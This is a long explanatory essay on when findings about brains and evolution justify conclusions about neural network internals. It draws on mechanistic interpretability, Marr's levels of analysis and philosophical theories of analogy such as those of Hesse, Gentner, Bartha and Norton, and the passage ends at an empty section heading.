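# When findings about brains and evolution transfer to the internals of neural networks

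## Brains, evolution and neural networks: what is compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic elements. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such networks compute internally. Its researchers borrow cell types, theories of memory and experimental methods from neuroscience. They also borrow ideas from evolutionary biology about what a long process of selection tends to produce. Some of these borrowings held up when researchers looked inside a network, but in other cases little more than the name carried over. The question is therefore when a finding about brains or evolution is a reason to believe something about a network's internals.

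### Inside a network

The basic element is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

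Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as input. The activations of a layer together define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The transformers behind current language models also have layers of units like these, along with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs examples through the network and measures how badly the output does on the training objective as a single number, the loss L. For every weight, it then calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. This is gradient descent, and training a large network takes a very large number of these steps. The procedure doesn't specify what any particular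 unit should respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Researchers search the finished network for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found units that respond to curves of a certain orientation and others that respond to dog heads. They treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of units, with a single unit as the simplest case. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that a feature's activation must affect what the model does about a concept as well as predict the concept's presence. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In one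 InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector uses window detectors for the top of its field of view and wheel detectors for the bottom.

Units and features do not always correspond one to one. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs; researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Olah and colleagues also found that the network has a dedicated car detector in one layer but spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs in the next. They called this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

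*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why superposition works well when features are rare. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either 0 or 1, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. They are read back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct if only one feature is present (h is 1 or −1) or if neither is (h is 0). If both are present, h is also 0, so both wrongly appear absent. When each feature is present independently 10 percent of the time, this error occurs in 1 percent of cases. Using h to store only the first feature, and always guessing that the second is absent, would produce an error in 10 percent of cases.

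Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that developed superposition. Whether large language models do the same is less settled, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. Finding a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several features, does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units will respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

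### Brains and natural selection

Biological neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuroscientist can place an electrode near a neuron in an animal's brain and count its spikes while the animal looks at pictures or moves about, and arrays of electrodes do this for many neurons at once. Human studies rely more on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue (voxels), each containing a great many neurons. Neuroscientists also intervene on the brain with lesions, drugs that silence a region, and optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how neuroscientists moved from studying single selective neurons to studying the joint activity of populations, and then how that activity changes over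 time. They argue that work on artificial vision networks has followed a very similar path.

Natural selection occurs when organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants lead to more surviving offspring than others. The more successful variants become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, this builds complex organs, including nervous systems, without foresight.

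### Five kinds of borrowing

People who set brains or evolution beside networks carry over rather different things, and a comparison that works for one may fail for another.

Researchers may apply a claim about what the brain represents to neural networks. For example, neuroscientists believe that some neurons in the visual system respond to curves, and Olah and colleagues report curve-detecting units in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

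A claim about how a system codes information differs from a claim about what it represents, because two systems could share a code and represent quite different things with it. Sparse coding, for example, is the idea that the visual system represents each image with a few active neurons out of many. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to this work. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set.

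Researchers can also borrow an algorithm, as when they look inside a trained network for an error signal that has been attributed to the brain. On a well-known account, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the same error drives certain learning algorithms in computer science. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) lists this account among several that work surprisingly well without ion channels, dendrites or spike timing.

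Others compare how the systems came to be. Evolution is slow, but it produced nervous systems that learn within a lifetime. Chris Olah compares this to GPT-3, an early large language model, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he describes as a rough note. GPT-3 needed an enormous amount of text to train, but afterwards it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

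Finally, researchers borrow methods. Linear probes are simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls them essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established brain-imaging technique. The same method can work on both brains and networks even if no finding about one holds for the other.

Claims that brains and neural networks share representations, codes or algorithms are claims about the networks' internals. A similarity in how brains and networks came about supports a claim about internals only if we also assume that similar processes produce similar products. A method borrowed from the study of brains or evolution provides evidence about internals only through the results of applying it to the network.

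### Marr's three levels

Much of the confusion in these comparisons comes from not saying how abstract the supposed similarity is. The computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level, or task, covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, which in a language model are the weights and units (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*).

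One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The total does not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. This follows from the task, addition, so it is as true of an old brass machine as of a program. Someone who opened the brass machine might find that it counts in tens and carries when a wheel passes nine. That finding would not hold for a program that adds in binary, even though both always give the same total.

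Findings at the level of the task can still be informative about networks. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. Ku and colleagues explain that such models should therefore do better when the correct answer is a common string, even where its frequency should be irrelevant. GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was 30 and with 17 percent when it was 29. This kind of difference can be predicted without examining the network's internals, so the result does not show how the model counts.

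Behavioural similarity to people has the same limit. When experimenters repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the probability of the same event, its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do. The similarity is real, but any procedure that estimates a probability by counting a few random samples produces the same pattern, whatever does the sampling.

Two artificial networks can match at one level of description and differ at another. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They also cite sparse autoencoders from separate training runs that differed in their individual features but matched in the larger subspaces containing those features. If two artificial networks can share an algorithm but carry it out with different parts, a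 match between a brain and a network at one level seems unlikely to settle whether they match at the next.

### Suggestion and evidence

An analogy can suggest a hypothesis or serve as evidence for one, though the second is much harder.

Somebody who knows about curve-sensitive neurons may well think of looking for curve-sensitive units, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In that case the idea comes from neuroscience, but the evidence comes from the network. Olah and colleagues showed the units artificial curves and rotated the images until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour responded instead. They also read the detection algorithm off the weights, then set the weights of a replacement by hand and got much the same behaviour. Some of these tests are classic methods of visual neuroscience, but their results would hold even if neuroscientists withdrew every claim about curve-sensitive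 neurons.

Using the brain as evidence means something stronger. The finding about the brain then has to raise the probability of the finding about the network before anyone has looked:

P(network has X | brain has X) > P(network has X)

The inequality holds only if there is some reason for the two systems to agree about X, for instance that both face the same task under similar limits. Without such a reason, the two sides are equal and the brain finding only suggests something to investigate. A finding therefore needs such a reason to transfer, in the sense used here.

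Hu and colleagues make the same distinction for inferences from models to the world. A mechanism found in a model is primarily a source of hypotheses that need independent testing, because the model may rely on computations quite unlike those that generated its training data. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), an article on AI models in brain science, goes further and argues that such hypotheses are useful even where the brain turns out to work differently. That seems right, since even a poor analogy can lead to a true hypothesis. A long record of hypotheses that proved true would be some evidence of an underlying similarity, provided the record also included those that failed.

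### What researchers can see and change

Researchers need to rely less on an analogy when they can check its conclusion directly, which is much easier in neural networks than in brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Olah, lists the reasons. A researcher with a copy of a network can record every unit on millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units later. The researcher can also read all the weights, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. Silencing a unit or editing a single weight is trivial. Different laboratories can study the identical network, while a neuroscientist soon loses access to a neuron they have studied. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons, and the corresponding early layers of InceptionV1 at roughly 1,000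 distinct units, few enough for people to study each one.

Many claims about a neural network can be tested directly on the network, so nobody needs to rely much on analogies with the brain. When someone does claim that a network matches a brain, the available brain data usually limit the comparison. It is far easier to learn from recordings what neurons respond to than how they depend on one another, so most comparisons will be of responses.

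The weights of many leading models never leave the company that trained them, and Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can often study only behaviour. Even full access to a network doesn't guarantee understanding. According to *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between the two fields, fully describing a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of units. A thousand units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 302 digits.

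### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how much the accumulated matches mean. Olah once doubted that the link between biological and artificial neural networks was more than "superficial", but by the time of his *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* he thought it "a very deep connection". He changed his mind because his own work kept turning up things that neuroscientists had already found, most recently units that respond to a concept in several forms, as concept cells in the human brain do. More cautious researchers see looser likenesses. Hu and colleagues stress that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it, so a cell and a unit that respond most strongly to the same picture may have quite different roles. Olah and colleagues had raised a related worry about comparisons between networks, that a detector for fur and a detector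 for dog bodies will be active on many of the same images without being the same feature. Publication is also selective, since a failed search for a match is less likely to be published than a striking match. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a match, and whether the matches are more numerous or more exact than one would expect of any two systems that had to process the same photographs.

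## Shared relations and surface resemblance

Logicians were asking when one likeness is a reason to expect another long before anyone trained a neural network. An argument from analogy has this form:

1. The source and the target both have P.
2. The source also has Q.
3. Therefore, plausibly, the target has Q, or something that corresponds to Q.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the earth does, and that several have moons. He therefore thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them too.

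The word "plausibly" can mean that the similarities make Q more probable in the target, which is what transfer requires, or only that Q deserves a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attract the fluid, and Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too, but he still wrote "Let the experiment be made."

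### Similarities across, causes down

John Maynard Keynes, better known as an economist, gave the name positive analogy in 1921 to the points on which source and target agree, and negative analogy to the points on which they differ. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that nobody has yet checked in the target, and Q starts out there. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in a table with one column for each system. Reid's looks like this:

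| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| has a moon | has moons |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

The horizontal relations, which run across the table, are similarities or differences between the two planets. The vertical relations, which run down a column, connect the properties of one planet with each other. Reid's horizontal relations are fine, but his vertical ones are a problem, because the argument is only as good as the connection between the upper rows and the last one. Orbiting the sun obviously bears on life, since the sun supplies light and heat, but it is much less clear what a moon contributes.

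John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds a little probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The hard part is judging which resemblances are irrelevant. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Everything has the same colour as itself, for instance, and if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans gather.

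Hesse therefore required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected an analogy once a known difference involved something essential to how the source works. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat by treating heat as a fluid, but fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the causal requirement is too strict, since Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction to points. The objection seems right if an analogy only has to justify an experiment, but it is less convincing if someone wants to rely on the conclusion without testing it.

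### Gentner's structure-mapping

Hesse also wanted the similarities to include observable ones, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection. But the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people who understand an analogy mostly ignore the objects' individual properties. A battery and a reservoir may both be cylindrical, but their shape is irrelevant to the analogy, which is that both store and release energy.

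Her theory depends on a distinction between kinds of statement. An attribute concerns one thing, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation concerns two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects other relations:

CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

A listener who hears the old comparison of the hydrogen atom with the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The listener discards attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and tries to carry the relations over, but doesn't keep all of them. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, and only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron.

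Gentner explains the difference by what she calls systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. For the sun (s) and a planet (p) at distance R, the system is

F = G·mₛ·mₚ/R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

where F is the attractive force, G a constant, m mass and a acceleration. For the nucleus (n) and the electron (e), with electric charges q and another constant k, the sizes of the corresponding quantities satisfy

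F = k·qₙ·qₑ/R² = mₑ·aₑ = mₙ·aₙ

In both systems the same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Mass is therefore tied to force, distance and motion, while temperature appears in neither line.

Gentner sorts comparisons by how well their attributes and relations match. In a literal similarity, both match, as with the sun and another yellow star that has planets orbiting it. In an analogy, the relations match but few of the attributes do. In a mere appearance match, the attributes match but few of the relations do. A sunflower looks like the sun, but how the sun works tells us nothing about how the flower works. The difference between literal similarity and analogy is one of degree, depending on how many attributes match.

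Two copies of InceptionV1 trained from different random weights would come close to literal similarity. A brain and a network share so few attributes that there can be at most an analogy between them. If we know only that a cell and a unit respond to the same pictures, we have a surface resemblance, however striking the pictures are. To establish an analogy, we would also need to know what drives each of them and what each of them drives in turn.

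People are better at judging analogies by shared relations than at using those relations to find analogies. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults consider an analogy sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* read a new scenario with the same underlying structure as an episode in one of the films, then had to come up with a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70 percent of participants when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, and by 30 percent when it didn't. Gentner adds that experts do better in their own field, and that things that look alike often do work alike. But few people are expert in both neuroscience and machine learning, so I expect the comparisons that occur to researchers to tend to be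 based on surface resemblance.

A well-connected mapping can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is as cold as Antarctica, so it matches Antarctica on more points than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold makes life harder to sustain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, counting the cold as one more match treats a reason against life as a reason for it. The analogy between the atom and the solar system also misleads, since quantum mechanics has replaced the picture of an electron travelling round the nucleus like a planet. Gentner's account allows for such errors, because on it a mapping produces only candidate inferences, which may be false of the target.

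### Bartha's test and Norton's objection

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, the philosopher Paul Bartha (2020) starts from the vertical relation and sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires the person making the argument to be able to state how P and Q are connected in the source, whether by a cause, a proof or an explanation. The second, potential for generalization, requires that nobody has a compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

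Bartha applies the conditions by listing the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the connection depends on. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and no critical factor can be known to lack one. Differences in other features don't count against the argument.

He illustrates this with rectangles. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y, then x + y is some constant c, the area is x(c − x), and calculus shows that this is greatest when x = c/2. The proof uses a formula for area, a constant perimeter and a test for finding a maximum. Boxes have a formula for volume, we can keep the total length of their edges constant, and there is a similar test for functions of two variables. These parallels make it reasonable to conjecture, regardless of how much a box looks like a rectangle,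 that the cube has the largest volume, which is true.

The philosopher John Norton thinks that no set of conditions like these can separate good analogies from bad ones. *The Material Theory of Induction* reviews analogies that looked good but failed. For example, whales live underwater, as fish do, and living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales have no gills. Bartha's test would rule out this inference only for someone who already knew that whales come up to breathe. Norton concludes that every such argument gets its force from facts about the particular systems, and that each refinement of the general rules leaves another gap for intuition to fill.

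His positive account rests on what he calls the fact of analogy, a fact that holds for both systems. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and joined the lit area, just as sunrise on the earth lights the peaks before the plains. He inferred that the moon has mountains and estimated that the highest was about four miles tall. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, Galileo could have replaced the earth in his comparison with a head turning towards a lantern, where the nose would play the part of a mountain.

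In another of Norton's cases, engineers measure how good an analogy is. A gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction and also loses heat to them. If the same mechanism causes both losses, then f/8 = St, where f is a measure of friction and St (the Stanton number) is a measure of heat transfer. Engineers would like to rely on the equation because friction is much easier to measure. They tested it by experiment, not by weighing similarities against differences, and found that it is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids.

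Bartha replies that he never offered a universal logic of analogy and agrees that there isn't one. He objects that Norton's account only works when the fact of analogy has support of its own, as it did in Galileo's optics. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that hydrogen's spectral lines might arise the way a tuning fork's notes do, and they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was what the analogy was supposed to make plausible. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to test it, whereas on Norton's account they had no warrant for it. Bartha concedes that when an analogy succeeds, somebody nearly always later finds a fact that unifies the two systems.

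The two positions are less opposed than they look. An argument that passes Bartha's test shows that its conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating. This is a good standard for deciding which neuroscientific ideas to look for in a network. But transfer needs more than the absence of known obstacles, and Norton is right to require a fact that covers both the brain and the network, supported by evidence independent of the analogy.

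### Genes with several effects, units with several features

Chris Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares polysemanticity to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects. Olah writes "neurons=genes" and says that one may possibly hold useful lessons about the other, but he draws no conclusion from the comparison.

A textbook case of pleiotropy is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder. A fault in one gene leaves the body without a working enzyme to convert the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. Phenylalanine builds up and damages the developing brain. The body also makes its pigment from tyrosine, so people with the disorder often have lighter skin and hair. The neural network example to compare with this is the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, assuming for now that superposition is why it responds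 to all three.

| | Gene (source) | Unit (target) | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | one gene, several effects | one unit, several features | yes |
| Direction | from the gene out to the traits | from the image in to the unit | no |
| Cause | one enzyme does one job, with several consequences | the network has more features than units | no |
| Condition | none about how often the traits occur together | works well if the features rarely occur together | no |
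| Intervention | a mutation can alter several traits | silencing the unit can disturb several features | yes |

The pairing matches in the first and last rows, but not in the rows between, which would explain the resemblance. Some other pleiotropic genes make a protein that does separate jobs in different tissues, which is closer to a unit with several roles. Even then, the causes would match only if a shortage of genes had led to the sharing.

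The last row's advice to expect side effects when editing a polysemantic unit is good, but genetics adds nothing to it. Interfering with any part that serves several purposes can disturb all of them. Removing a fuse that supplies two rooms, for example, cuts the power to both. Gentner would call this principle an abstraction, a general relational structure that applies to the unit directly.

Even if genes with many effects evolve slowly because a mutation that improves one effect tends to spoil another, we can't infer by analogy that polysemantic units change slowly in training. The explanation for genes requires both that a gene has several effects and that mutations arise without regard to them. Polysemantic units have a counterpart to the several effects, but not to the undirected mutations, because gradient descent computes how each weight affects the total loss before changing it. Under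 Bartha's test, this difference is a critical disanalogy.

The conclusion might still be true. If the training examples for one feature push a weight up by 0.3 and those for another push it down by 0.3, the weight stays where it is. But this reason comes from the arithmetic of training, and a researcher could check it by recording the weights.

The pairing does suggest a decent question. In phenylketonuria, effects that look unrelated have a single origin. Perhaps the cat faces and car fronts also share some arrangement of shapes that the unit detects and that people have no word for. A researcher could show the unit that arrangement without the cat or the car. If it responded just as strongly, the unit would have one feature after all, and calling it polysemantic would have been a mistake. The idea is worth testing because the researcher would lose only an afternoon if the result were negative.

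### How far Olah's note can be trusted

Olah calls the analogies on his list weaker than the familiar comparisons with the brain, and says the selection leans towards work he took part in. He also says that he is a lay person on evolution, relied heavily on popular books, and may have misunderstood something.

A further problem, which he doesn't raise, is that the note matches genes with different things in different entries, whereas Gentner's mappings are one-to-one. In the entry on pleiotropy, genes correspond to units. In another entry DNA corresponds to the weights, and in a third the genes are features that compete during training. Each comparison may be useful by itself, but a reader can't combine them to conclude something about units from what the note suggests about features.

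One entry has much more relational structure than the pairing with pleiotropy. Genes form networks in which the product of one gene switches others on or off, and biologists have catalogued small wiring patterns that recur in these networks. In the toggle switch, two genes suppress each other and each promotes its own activity, so whichever gene becomes more active tends to stay more active. Olah finds the same pattern in the InceptionV1 circuit for dog heads, where the detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads suppress each other. InceptionV1 has no loops, so he has to treat each layer as a later moment in time than the one before it.

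Here the parts depend on one another in similar ways, and some conclusions carry over. A small early advantage for one side should grow from layer to layer, for the same reason as in the cell. But the switch's ability to hold its setting doesn't carry over. A genetic toggle can stay set after the signal has gone because the loop keeps running, while InceptionV1 processes each image in a single pass, so nothing keeps the switch set for the next image. Olah also warns that biologists' methods for finding such patterns rely on sparse wiring, which neural networks don't have by default.

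He changed his mind about the brain because his own findings matched those of neuroscientists, not for any of these reasons. His example is the multimodal neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. He also found neuroscientists' advice valuable, though he still thinks it important to watch for differences between brains and neural networks. Such matches may show that brains and vision networks have something in common, but they don't identify what it is, so they are a poor guide to which finding will match next. They also don't support the comparison with pleiotropy, which has no similar record of matching findings.

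### Likeness in name only

Sometimes the resemblance is only a shared word. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, written when researchers coded most AI programs by hand and chose a name for every part, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about names he called "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples, and explains the mistake as using them without evidence that the part does what the word means in people. The mistake is easy to make, and according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making it himself.

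"Curve detector" is a fair name for a unit because Olah and colleagues tested what the unit responds to and how it does so. Their results would be the same whatever they had called the unit.

"Attention" is a harder case because the operation it names in a transformer bears some likeness to human attention. For each position in a text, an attention head calculates a set of weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from various positions. A larger weight on one word leaves less for the rest, and people who concentrate on one thing often fail to notice another in plain view. The usual explanation for this in people is that they can only process so much at once. In the transformer, the weights compete because the formula makes them add up to one, and they compete only within a single head. A low weight in one head doesn't show that the model missed the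 word, since any of the many other heads working on the same text may pick it up. Researchers can test whether the model used the word by changing it and looking at the output. Few people would have thought of the comparison with human attention if the inventors had called the same operation "weighted averaging".

Human memory and chatbot "memory" may have even less in common. In some chatbots the word refers to a file of notes that the software adds to the prompt. People's memories can change when they recall them, but that is no reason to expect the file to change when the program reads it.

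## Causes that brains and networks may have in common

When a brain and a network have more in common than a word, the cause of the similarity determines what else they are likely to share. Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. *Comparative Thinking in Biology* (Currie, 2021) describes how they compare an organism both with its ancestral relatives and with similar outcomes of evolution elsewhere. There are five explanations to consider for a match between a brain and a network, and several may be true at once.

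### Five explanations of a match

Homology, which is likeness inherited from a common ancestor, supports the widest inferences. A human arm and a bat's wing contain the same bones because both animals descend from an early mammal that had them, so an anatomist can use the arm to predict even details of the wing that don't help with flight. Neuroscientists rely on homology when they study macaques to learn about human vision. Brains and neural networks have no common ancestor, so homology can't support inferences from one to the other. Something like it is common between networks, though, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. The new model starts with all the old one's weights, useful or not.

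Convergence occurs when similar pressures independently produce similar solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of swimming fins, which evolved separately in several lineages. A shark's fin and a dolphin's flipper have much the same outline because both have to push against water, but the fin contains cartilage and the flipper contains the finger bones of a land mammal. Convergence therefore lets us infer little beyond what the function requires.

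Which networks a finding about brains should transfer to depends on what made the two alike. In a speculative paper, *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) propose that the cause is very general, because any system that has to predict a changing world with limited resources does best to represent whatever stays stable as conditions change. They also give a simpler explanation, that brains and vision networks match because they process similar images, for a similar task, with a similar architecture. If that is the cause, a finding should transfer to networks that share those three things, and there is no reason to expect it in others. To test the two explanations, Dittrich and Kinne suggest holding the data and architecture fixed and varying how much conditions change during training. If the match with the brain improved by more than the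 network's accuracy would predict, that would favour the general explanation. Without such results, it is safer to assume the simpler one.

A network can also match people because it has imitated them. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and people chose the categories and captions for many collections of photographs. If a language model represents orange as between red and yellow, it may have learned this arrangement from sentences by people who see colours that way. We could then expect the model to match people on other things they put into words, but we would have no reason to expect its internal steps to resemble the ones the eye and brain use to work out a colour. A match that also appeared in a network trained on uncaptioned footage from a fixed camera would be hard to explain as imitation.

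Network designers may have copied a shared feature from the brain. In the cat's visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells, which respond to an edge at one place, and "complex" cells, which tolerate small shifts in its position. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this pattern in 1980, and convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 still apply small local detectors across an image, layer after layer. This shared structure is not evidence of convergence, because it was borrowed. But training sets the detectors' weights, so a match in what they respond to can be new evidence, though only to the extent that the borrowed design did not already guarantee it.

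Finally, the match may be an artefact of the analysis, in which case it supports no conclusion about the network. James Whittington and William Dorrell point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that principal component analysis, which reduces recordings from many neurons to a few dimensions, makes place cells and grid cells look very similar, although the two types of cell appear to serve different purposes. False matches can also come from fitting, because researchers usually compare a network with brain recordings by fitting a mapping from one to the other, and a flexible enough mapping could find a match almost anywhere. Cao and Yamins answer this worry with controls. Untrained networks, layers that correspond to a different brain area, and even neurons from other brain areas all predicted the recordings less well than the appropriate layer of a trained network.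 The result for untrained networks also suggests that borrowing is not the whole explanation, since an untrained network can have the same borrowed design.

### The argument from shared constraints

Convergence is the only one of these explanations that could justify transferring findings about how the brain computes, as opposed to what people say or what designers copied. The argument runs as follows:

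1. The brain and the network both perform a certain task well.
2. Among the mechanisms that the two systems could have acquired, only a few perform the task well, and those few are alike in certain respects.
3. The finding about the brain concerns one of those respects.
4. Therefore the finding probably holds for the network.

Cao and Yamins use this reasoning to argue that networks can explain brains. Similarity is symmetrical, so the same premises would also support a conclusion about networks.

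The idea that few mechanisms will do comes from what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the smaller its set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A network could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background in many ways. Sorting real photographs into a thousand categories is much harder, so any two networks that manage it should have more in common. Cao and Yamins therefore warn that simplifying a task in order to understand it, as experimenters normally do, may let in solutions quite unlike the brain's.

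Cao and Yamins acknowledge that their principle is a tautology. If every solution to A also solves B, then A cannot have more solutions than B. But the argument depends on the solutions being similar, and a smaller set can be nearly as varied as a larger one. Suppose a website requires eight-character passwords and then adds that one character must be a digit. Fewer passwords now qualify, but apart from the digit, they are no more alike than before. Cao and Yamins claim only that solutions to a hard task will be similar in functionally relevant ways, and the digit is one such similarity. Their principle therefore supports transferring findings about whatever features the task requires, but researchers still have to identify those features.

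The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. Neither playing chess nor recognising faces is harder than the other in this sense, and a network that sorts photographs doesn't strictly solve the problem of the two shapes until someone attaches a new output to it.

### Many solutions may remain

Some differences between solutions remain no matter how hard the task is. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the task requires the output to be six times the input. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Both networks give the same output for every input, so no performance test could distinguish them. Larger linear networks have the same freedom, because one layer can mix the activity of its units in almost any way if the next layer reverses the mixing.

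Adding a penalty to the task can remove much of this freedom. If training also penalises w₁² + w₂², the weights 2 and 3 incur a penalty of 13, and 1 and 6 incur 37. The penalty is smallest, at 12, when both weights have size √6, which leaves only their shared sign undetermined. Whittington and Dorrell cite a similar result for linear networks. Without a penalty, two networks could compute the same function with different internals, but a penalty on large weights removed this mismatch.

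Architecture also affects which algorithm a network learns for a given family of tasks. Whittington and Dorrell describe work on networks that had to remember sequences. Recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each step, learned to keep items in separate slots, much as the prefrontal cortex seems to. Recurrent networks with an added external memory learned to track a position by adding up movements, much as the hippocampal formation seems to. Knowing that the brain uses slots is therefore not enough to predict whether a given network will.

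Network size has a similar effect. Cao and Yamins suggest that comparisons will be most informative when a network is just large enough for its task. Today's large models have far more units than most single tasks need, so they may have many ways to solve a task that a small network could solve in only a few.

Cao and Yamins give two reasons to think that few designs work for object recognition. Engineers tried many things that failed before they found designs that worked, and evolution and computer vision arrived at similar solutions by independent paths. The failures show that working designs were hard for people to find, but many could still exist. Cao and Yamins add that the engineers wanted to win image-sorting contests and knew hardly any neuroscience, but used models whose inventors had drawn on it decades earlier. The similarity is still striking, though it would be stronger evidence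 if the two paths had been fully separate.

If every animal we examine solves a problem in the same way, the task may allow only one solution, or it may allow several very different ones and a distant ancestor happened to acquire one that all its descendants kept. The similarity among the animals doesn't show which explanation is right. Cao and Yamins expect artificial networks to resemble the brain in the first case and see no reason to expect it in the second. Similar solutions in distant lineages would be better evidence that the task allows only one, because otherwise separate ancestors would have had to reach the same solution by chance.

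### The brain's task is often unknown

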